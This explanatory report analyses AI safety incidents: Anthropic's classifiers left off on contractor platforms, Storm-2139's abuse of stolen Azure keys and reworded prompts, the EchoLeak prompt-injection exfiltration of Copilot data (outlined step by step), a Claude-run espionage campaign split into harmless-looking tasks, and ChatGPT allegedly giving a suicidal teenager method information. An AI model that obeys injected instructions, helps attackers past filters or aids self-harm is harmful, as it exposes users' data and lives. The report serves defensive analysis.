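The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported a much larger gap, citing a risk assessment that Anthropic published in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no one received flags that might have revealed the problem.

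Anthropic later had a Claude model read every message people sent during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes. This is reassuring, but the review relied on another model and would have missed any harmful biology that model failed to spot. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind had become more likely.

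The red-teaming rates don't capture a failure like this, because the testers attacked a system that was switched on. Outsiders would also have had no way to discover the failure. A trust that elects part of Anthropic's board can demand an external audit of these risk reports, but The Next Web noted that the trust had not done so.

In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the password-like code that lets a program call a model, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

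## Stolen keys and a data leak: two incidents on Microsoft's cloud

The contractors who misused an API key at Anthropic had some right to be on its systems. In a larger case at Microsoft, outsiders used valid keys stolen from paying customers, resold the access, and made thousands of abusive images on a service that had both content filters and abuse monitoring. A few months later, researchers found that an attacker without any credentials could send a single email that would make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's assistant for office work, send out a customer's internal data.

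### How exposed keys became a business

An API key for Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft offered OpenAI's models, is a string of 52 random letters and numbers, too long to guess. The service treats anyone who has a copy as the customer and gives them access to the text and image models the customer has set up. Developers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and criminals use software to search for them.

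Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia, dates the abuse from July 26, 2024. Microsoft has given differing accounts of how the group, which it calls Storm-2139, got the keys. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes members collecting exposed credentials from public sources. In May 2025, Microsoft wrote that customers had left the keys on a public platform. It was more cautious in court, saying it didn't know exactly how the group had obtained all of them. It had also found that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in breached data, so some keys may have come from there.

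Microsoft divides the group into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote a program that let buyers request images without knowing how to code. They also ran a relay server that passed the requests to Azure with stolen keys and saved the images on a computer in Virginia. The providers adapted these tools and sold access, often at several prices. The customers whose keys had been stolen paid for the computing. An anonymous tipster told Microsoft's lawyers that one relay had more than 3,500 users, but this is unverified.

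Many of the images were sexual and showed celebrities without their consent. Others were violent or hateful, and the targets included women and people of colour. Microsoft kept the celebrities' names, the images and the prompts out of its filings. The abuse it describes there involves images, but the same keys could also have given access to text models.

### Which safeguard failed

The content filters rejected some prompts, but users reworded those and shared the versions that worked. The group's software also reported whether Azure had rejected a prompt, so users could learn from each failed attempt. Microsoft says it has since closed the gaps these users exploited, but it gives no detection rates from before or after the change.

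The identity check failed earlier. A key identifies the customer to charge but not the person using it, and key-based login was the default for most Azure services. Microsoft advised customers to use Entra ID, its sign-in service, for live products, or to replace their keys regularly. Customers who published their keys made a serious mistake, but the default made the consequences worse because anyone who copied a key could use it.

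The amended complaint covers seven users whom Microsoft had not identified by name. Three of them used stolen access but didn't appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, so a better content filter would have had nothing to block.

A data perimeter would probably have stopped all seven. If a bank's Azure account accepted requests only from the bank's own network, a stolen key would not work from the group's relay server.

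Monitoring helped, but only after the abuse had begun. Microsoft's incident team noticed the first stolen key on a Friday in July and cancelled it. More keys then appeared on an anonymous message board. Microsoft doesn't say whether its abuse monitoring, which normally warns the customer, first alerted the team. A bank could also notice this kind of theft from an unexpected rise in its bill.

The group kept using stolen keys until at least September 17, more than seven weeks after the first discovery. Microsoft said the abuse would have continued if it had not cancelled and replaced the affected customers' keys, and it expected the group to return if they got new ones. Microsoft had a legal reason to stress the stolen keys, since its computer fraud claim depends on unauthorised access. Its account is plausible anyway, because cancelling a key blocks every request made with it, however the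 user words the prompt.

Investigators traced many of the images through Content Credentials, a label that Microsoft attaches to pictures made with its AI. The group's software could remove the label, so this method would have missed some images.

### The lawsuit and later thefts

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people on December 19, 2024. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that a judge allowed the company to seize a website that Microsoft called instrumental to the scheme. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group began blaming one another, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. Some members also published the lawyers' personal details.

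On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four people: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It alleges that all four had access to the group's tools and to stolen credentials. Yuen's version of the relay used Google's cloud, apparently with keys stolen from Google's customers. The Record reported that Microsoft withheld the names of two more people, in Illinois and Florida, because of possible criminal investigations. In May 2025, Microsoft said it was referring other people to law enforcement in the US and elsewhere.

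Microsoft has announced little progress since then. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, its list of legal actions with entries up to June 2026, reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases, but only the seizure of domains for Storm-2139. The claims against the four named people therefore remain allegations.

Criminals have also found new ways to collect keys. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub, a site where developers publish code, for the passwords that programs use to identify themselves. The agents then used those passwords to act inside the victims' organisations. This theft is more serious than Storm-2139's because it gives the thief access to the company's systems as well as its AI models.

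Gateways are another target, because they may hold the keys to several models. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed gateways in which intruders collected credentials and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. A bank that adds a gateway for screening therefore has to protect it as carefully as the models behind it.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and messages. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found a way to use that search to steal a company's data, and reported it privately to Microsoft. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

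Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public information:

1. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts private information into the web address of an image in its answer.
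4. The employee's app tries to load the image automatically, and the request carries the information to the attacker.

Microsoft had a prompt-injection classifier in place, and it did not stop the attack.

Security researchers call this a "zero-click" flaw because the employee doesn't have to open a link or an attachment. The employee does have to use Copilot, but that is expected at a company that pays for it. Copilot could reveal only what that employee was allowed to read, so an attack on a senior manager would be far more damaging than one on a new trainee.

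Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, which counts as critical (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished in May 2025, about four months after the report. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Security made the flaw public on June 11.

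No customer is known to have lost data. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's advisory described the flaw as not exploited. Customers would have had difficulty checking this themselves, because an attacker could use the email to tell Copilot not to mention the email, and the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. The evidence that no data was lost is therefore mainly Microsoft's own records. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a live product, but the only people known to have used it were the researchers who reported it.

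### Why a data perimeter doesn't stop this kind of leak

An assistant can leak data in this way if it reads content from outside, has access to private data, and has some way to send information out. Copilot met all three conditions. Each step of EchoLeak could also pass a data perimeter's checks:

| Step | Who or what acts | Why the perimeter allows it |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | An outside sender | Companies have to accept email from outsiders |
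| Copilot searches internal files | Copilot, on the employee's behalf | The employee has permission to read them |
| The app requests the image | The employee's own device | The request goes to a Microsoft service that the company trusts |

The attacker never logs in or touches the files. Copilot follows the attacker's instructions with the employee's permissions, and no rule about identities or networks detects that combination. The same perimeter could have stopped Storm-2139, whose members used valid stolen keys from outside the permitted network.

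The bank's customer chatbot is less exposed if it can see only one customer's account and can't load web pages or images. An assistant for the bank's staff is riskier because it may read thousands of documents, and strangers can email the people who use it.

### Fixed rules or better classifiers

Companies can respond to such attacks by training classifiers to recognise more injections. They can also set fixed rules that limit what the assistant may read or send, whether or not anything looks suspicious. Reddy and Gujral recommend using both and describe several kinds of rule. They mention that some rules make an assistant less useful but didn't measure this, so most of the drawbacks in the table are estimated from how each measure works.

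| Measure | How it limits a leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Allow links and images only from approved addresses | Data has fewer ways out | Users lose some useful links, and staff have to maintain the list |
| Use internal sources only, unless the user asks for others | A stranger's email rarely reaches the model together with private files | The assistant misses outside emails that would answer the question |
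| Limit which files the assistant can read | An attacker can steal less | Setup takes longer, and some answers get worse |
| Ask the user before contacting an outside address | A person can stop the request | Users face interruptions and may approve requests out of habit |
| Improve the classifier | Fewer attacks reach the model | Each check takes time and money, false alarms remain, and so do some misses |

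The main argument for fixed rules is that they don't depend on recognising an attack. If the app never loads images from outside, an attacker can't use an image to send data out, however they word the instruction. A classifier has to catch every attack, and even PIGuard, which had the best balance among the injection detectors in BELLS-O, missed about 8% of them.

A classifier can also make Copilot ignore harmless emails. If a large bank received 100,000 outside emails a day and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.3% of them, PIGuard's rate on the injection tests, Copilot would ignore 300 harmless emails a day, and employees would probably never learn which ones.

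But EchoLeak only partly supports the case for rules, because the attack also got past two of them. One rule removed outside links from Copilot's answers but didn't cover every kind of link. The other let the app load images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that could pass requests on to other sites. Exceptions like this weaken a fixed rule. Large companies tend to approve their own services in bulk, and a single service that forwards requests can let data out.

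Engineers can repair a gap in a rule more easily than a gap in a classifier. Once they know that a rule misses one kind of link, they can extend the rule to cover it and test that the new rule always applies. Retraining a classifier on one attack makes similar attacks less likely to succeed, but nobody can be sure that a newly worded attack will fail.

Some safeguards work only if the model follows instructions, even though they look like fixed rules. For example, developers can put tags around outside text and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. This is easy to do and keeps the email available to the assistant, but the model may still follow instructions in the email. Excluding the email from the search separates it from the model more reliably.

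That separation can make an assistant much less useful. Suppose a bank employee asks Copilot to compare a supplier's emailed offer with the internal budget. Copilot needs the outside email and the private file together, which is the combination the rule is meant to prevent. The bank could allow this only when the employee selects the email, which would keep strangers' unread messages out of most answers. An employee could still select a malicious email by mistake.

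Limits on links and images also don't stop an injection that changes the answer instead of stealing data. An email might make Copilot give an employee the wrong account number for a payment, without any information leaving the company. A classifier might catch the instruction, and so might an employee who can see that the answer came from an outside email. Reddy and Gujral recommend showing users when an answer draws on outside sources.

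The paper's ratings of the measures deserve some caution. It rates approved addresses, strict limits on loading images, and human approval as effective against the automatic leak, but does not rate separating internal from outside sources as effective. Yet elsewhere it argues that EchoLeak "fails by design" if emails from unknown senders never contribute to answers about internal projects. It also calls the ratings both theoretical and results from "our tests", although the researchers ran no experiments.

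For an assistant that reads both strangers' emails and private records, the stronger case is for first restricting how it can send data out, then adding a classifier as an extra layer. Some of the attacks the classifier misses would then do less harm, because an instruction that reaches the model can leak data only if a way to send it out remains. Strict rules would bring few benefits for a public chatbot with no private data, since there is little to steal.

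### Later leaks in Copilot

After EchoLeak, according to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began removing certain links and images from outside content before Copilot reads it, and reportedly gave customers an option to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Neither Microsoft's public vulnerability notices nor Reddy and Gujral's study includes a test of how many attacks these changes stop.

Researchers and Microsoft have continued to find flaws that could expose data. In August 2025, two months after the EchoLeak announcement, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) listed another in Copilot's chat product, with a severity of 8.2. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* records one more, which the company says it has fully fixed. Neither notice explains how an attack would work, so it is unclear whether the EchoLeak repairs should have prevented it.

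A better comparison is SearchLeak, which the security firm Varonis found in Copilot's search function for companies. The Next Web reported that an attacker could have stolen emails, calendar entries and files if an employee clicked one link. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag it. It also contained the instruction for Copilot, so the employee didn't have to type anything.

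Microsoft's official notice for SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (June 4, 2026), rates the flaw critical but gives it a score of only 6.5. The score is lower partly because the victim has to click. Without that condition, the same formula gives 7.5. Microsoft recorded no exploitation and had already fixed the flaw, so customers again did not need to take any action.

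SearchLeak would have sent data out in a similar way to EchoLeak. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, explains that the data would have left through Bing's image search, another Microsoft service. A year after EchoLeak, Microsoft had evidently closed one route by which a trusted service could carry private data to an outsider, but not all of them. This doesn't prove that the EchoLeak fix failed, because SearchLeak's instruction arrived through a link and not an email.

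Varonis also found a flaw in both the personal and company versions of Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in August 2026. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes another specially made link that could run a prompt without the user's consent and send out data from connected services. A rule that separates internal from outside sources is hard to apply to links, because the instruction arrives as if the employee had typed it. An app could instead show the prompt and wait for the employee to press a button, which would take one extra click.

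A customer can test some of this without waiting for the next disclosure. The bank's security team could put a fake client record in a test account, send that account harmless instructions by email and by link, and watch for any request that carries the fake data out. The team could repeat the test after each major Copilot update, with Microsoft's permission where its terms require it, since a new feature may give Copilot another source to read or another service to contact.

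## What happened after users were flagged: three cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

In three cases, automated systems detected signs of danger, but people still died or came under attack. The systems were OpenAI's in the first two cases, a teenager's suicide and a school shooting, and Anthropic's in the third, a spying campaign.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26 and expanded their claims in October. They allege that OpenAI's software detected the danger hundreds of times but never stopped a conversation.

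The family's lawyers set out the numbers in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software gave every message and uploaded image a probability score in categories such as self-harm and violence, and that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm:

| Alleged confidence | Messages | Share of the 377 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 23 | 6% |
| Over 50%, up to 90% | 158 | 42% |
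| 50% or less | 196 | 52% |

Even a threshold of 90% would have left 23 flags to act on, so if the figures are right, a lack of warnings wasn't the main problem. The lawyers also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. By then, they say, Adam was having more than 300 chats a day, so the flags were about 1% of the total. That share might have seemed too small to worry about, but counting flags per user would have shown at least a sixfold rise.

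The screening also allegedly missed a photograph that Adam sent hours before his death, scoring it 0% for self-harm, although his earlier messages would have made its meaning clear.

OpenAI may not have had these scores at the time. The lawyers describe them as records made in real time but don't explain how they obtained them. OpenAI's moderation service is free for anyone to use, so someone with the saved chats could have calculated similar scores afterwards. Scores calculated that way would show what the classifier could detect, but not that OpenAI knew about it.

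According to the lawyers, ChatGPT repeatedly suggested that Adam seek help but then continued the conversations, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. They point out that ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text, and argue that OpenAI could have ended these conversations too.

Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that the family's October amendment added an allegation that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards in the months before Adam's death. The family's lawyers say OpenAI originally required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. They say OpenAI instructed it in May 2024 to stay in such conversations and let users feel heard, then removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025.

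A model can keep talking to a suicidal person without answering questions about suicide methods. This addresses the reasonable concern that an outright refusal can leave the person with nobody to talk to.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court answer of November 25, 2025, reported by Claims Journal (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

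Both accounts of the chats could be accurate, because the family's lawyers also describe many suggestions to seek help. The figure of 100 supports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT offered support, but it also makes it harder to argue that the danger was difficult to detect.

#### Later changes and the state of the case

On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It has since made several changes:

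- Parental controls, from September 2025, let parents link their account to a teenager's. If OpenAI's system and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, the company may alert the parents, who can't read the chats.
- OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a similar option for adults, who can name someone for OpenAI to notify.
- ChatGPT can now use short safety summaries, which carry forward relevant warning signs. OpenAI reported that its default model's safe-response performance improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These relative figures don't reveal how many unsafe answers remain.

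No court has decided whether the family's allegations are true. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped Raine with other suits over ChatGPT in one coordinated proceeding. Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers in August 2026 to lead the plaintiffs' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

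The number of cases is still growing. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits on December 1. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported the same day that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. Eight state attorneys general also sued the company in October. The states mainly accuse it of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

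### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed two family members at home. The attacker then killed five children and a teacher at a school before committing suicide. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account, and staff then considered whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not contact the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

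CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had considered a referral. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites press reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, some wanted to contact the police, and company leaders decided against it. Edelson represents the Raines, so it has an interest in making OpenAI look bad. O'Leary's letter doesn't describe what the attacker wrote, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time.

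The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave that account's details to the police.

#### How the referral rules changed

Under its August 2025 policy, OpenAI might refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By February 2026, O'Leary wrote, the company had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 to the police.

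In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI commits more firmly to notifying the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. The risk must still be imminent, so reviewers have to judge how soon someone might act.

O'Leary's letter suggests that work on the new criteria began several months before she wrote it, possibly before the shooting, but doesn't give the date they took effect. If they were in force by January, rechecking accounts banned under the old rules might have found this one in time. A company that loosens its referral criteria should also recheck its most serious old cases.

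#### Canada's response

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting in Ottawa two days before the letter. They later called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, and Solomon's office said it was reviewing the company's promises. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, local crisis resources for users, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular reviews of the thresholds for detecting violence. These commitments are voluntary, and the letter didn't create a legal duty for OpenAI or its competitors to report anyone.

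OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. DW reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". On April 29, 2026, seven victims' families sued in federal court in California. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that the families allege ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous and that OpenAI decided not to warn the police. Those claims are also unproven.

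### Anthropic's espionage case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that used Claude to break into organisations' computers. The company's Threat Intelligence team attributed it to a Chinese state-backed group. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work.

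The attackers presented the work as defensive security testing and split it into small technical tasks. Anthropic said it noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 because the attack was sustained. By then the attackers had already launched their campaign, and a small number of the break-ins succeeded.

Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. That is a long time for a victim whose files are being copied, but an investigation can reveal accounts and victims that an immediate ban on the first account would have missed. Attackers also learn from a ban that they have been noticed.

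Anthropic warned the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. It disclosed the attack publicly in November, about two months after discovering it. It added classifiers for this kind of misuse and began developing tools to detect it earlier. It later gave Claude Fable 5 dedicated cybersecurity classifiers.

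Most of what is known about the campaign comes from Anthropic's own investigation. The company had a reason to emphasise how well it responded, although publishing the report also meant admitting that its safeguards had failed to prevent the attack.

### Why requests that look harmless are hard to screen

A classifier that checks one message at a time judges each message on its own. In the espionage case, many individual tasks could have come from an honest security tester. They were harmful because of the whole sequence they formed and because the computers' owners had not given permission. Claude could not reliably check whether they had.

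Weak evidence can add up over a conversation. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and a certain kind of request is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. After one such request, the chance that the user is an attacker is still only about 0.03%. If the requests were independent pieces of evidence, the chance would rise to about 40% after eight and 86% after ten:

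| Suspicious requests | How much the evidence multiplies the odds | Chance that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 81 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 40% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 86% |

Real requests are not independent. Someone testing a company's defences with permission might send all ten, so the sequence helps distinguish attackers from ordinary programmers but not from security professionals. Telling attackers from security professionals requires identity checks like those Anthropic uses for life scientists.

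Long conversations also make the model's own refusals less reliable. The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5, a later model. They say that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on self-harm instructions when tested with single prompts, but 73.5% when tested with conversations of several turns. The second test may also have contained harder questions, so length might not explain the whole difference. Still, a customer who saw only the first score would have expected a much safer product.

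Amazon's session-aware checks and OpenAI's safety summaries are both meant to solve this by giving the software more context. This reduces users' privacy, because the company has to keep or summarise what they said earlier. A mistaken summary could also carry over into a user's later conversations. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good but leaves room for errors. Even software with a complete record of each account's conversations would miss an attacker who divides the work among several accounts, unless the company can link them.

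### What a company can do after a flag

Each response solves a different part of the problem:

| Response | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the message or end the chat | Withholds dangerous help immediately | The user can try again elsewhere, and a person in crisis may feel rejected |
| Direct the user to support | Offers help without telling anyone else | The user can ignore it |
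| Alert a parent or trusted contact | Involves someone who can check on the user | It must be set up beforehand, and the contact may be part of the problem |
| Ban the account | Stops further use of that account | The user can open another, and the company may lose sight of the danger |
| Warn the likely victim | Gives the victim time to prepare | The company has to know who the victim is |
| Tell the police | Involves people who can visit the user and check other records | A mistake can seriously harm an innocent person |

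Blocking makes the most sense when the danger comes from the model's help, as with hacking. Blocking alone is a poor response to suicidal thoughts, because ChatGPT can withhold information about suicide methods and still talk to the person. OpenAI says it trains the model to do this.

Warning victims was more practical in the espionage case than it would have been in Tumbler Ridge. Anthropic could identify the organisations under attack, which could then search their systems for intruders. A person who writes about violence may never name a target, so the company may have nobody to warn except the police.

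Bans can protect other people as well as the company. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (April 2026) reported that a California judge had ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended until a hearing on May 6. His ex-girlfriend had told the court that he used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it to plan threats. A ban seems worthwhile in such a case, but it wouldn't stop him from using another company's chatbot or going to her house.

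### Whether to call the police earlier

The main argument for referring users to police earlier is that a ban doesn't change a person's intentions. After OpenAI closed the account in June 2025, the attacker was still free to plan, and the company had told nobody outside it. Police might have known something OpenAI didn't, such as whether the person had access to weapons. A report that looks weak to a chatbot company could matter more to a local officer who has that information. A referral would have given police a chance to prevent the shooting, though nobody can know whether they would have succeeded.

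Waiting for a clear plan is also risky, because people don't always describe one. OpenAI acknowledged this when it stopped expecting users to mention a target, means and timing.

Supporters of earlier referral can also point to the duties of therapists. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) described a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her to kill herself, but it also didn't report the danger, as a human therapist would have had to do. The comparison is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions before deciding, while a reviewer at OpenAI may have only text that could be fiction, a joke or an angry exaggeration.

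Privacy is the most immediate objection. Many people tell a chatbot things they haven't told their family. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* reported that users reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned chats and might report threats. OpenAI said at the time that it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police because ChatGPT conversations were so private. Human review adds to the intrusion, as it does for Microsoft's customers, although sending unreviewed flags to the police would be far worse.

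False alarms are a serious problem even with human review, because most flags can be wrong when real danger is rare. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If OpenAI wrongly referred one user in a million each week, police would receive about 900 mistaken reports a week, or roughly 47,000 a year. Officers would have less time for real threats, and some of the people they visited would be frightened or hurt. Edelson notes that OpenAI warned that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person.

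Referral could also deter people from seeking help. Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts may not mention them if doing so could bring police to the door, and then ChatGPT couldn't suggest a crisis line or a doctor. This seems likely to happen to some extent, but the anger in 2025 doesn't show how many people stopped talking. Someone determined to hurt others could also move to an open-weight model on a private computer.

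These objections are strongest against automatic reports and weakest in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where trained staff had already read the conversations and considered them serious enough for a ban. Such cases are a tiny fraction of all flags, and carefully reviewing each one again for a possible police report would add little to the loss of privacy. A company should lower its threshold for referring these cases to police before it considers reporting many more people.

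For suicide risk, it will often be better to alert a parent or trusted contact first, rather than the police. Adam Raine's parents allege that they learned of ChatGPT's role only when they searched his devices after his death. An alert might have given them a chance to act, although under the present system they would have had to link their account to his first. Parental alerts would also need exceptions for teenagers who are afraid of their parents.

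O'Leary promised in the letter that OpenAI would do more work on transparency about its reports to the police. The most useful figures would be the number of people referred, the share whom police considered a real danger, and the number of serious cases that the company found only afterwards. With these, outsiders could begin to judge whether the looser criteria prevent violence or mostly lead to police visits to people who pose no real danger.
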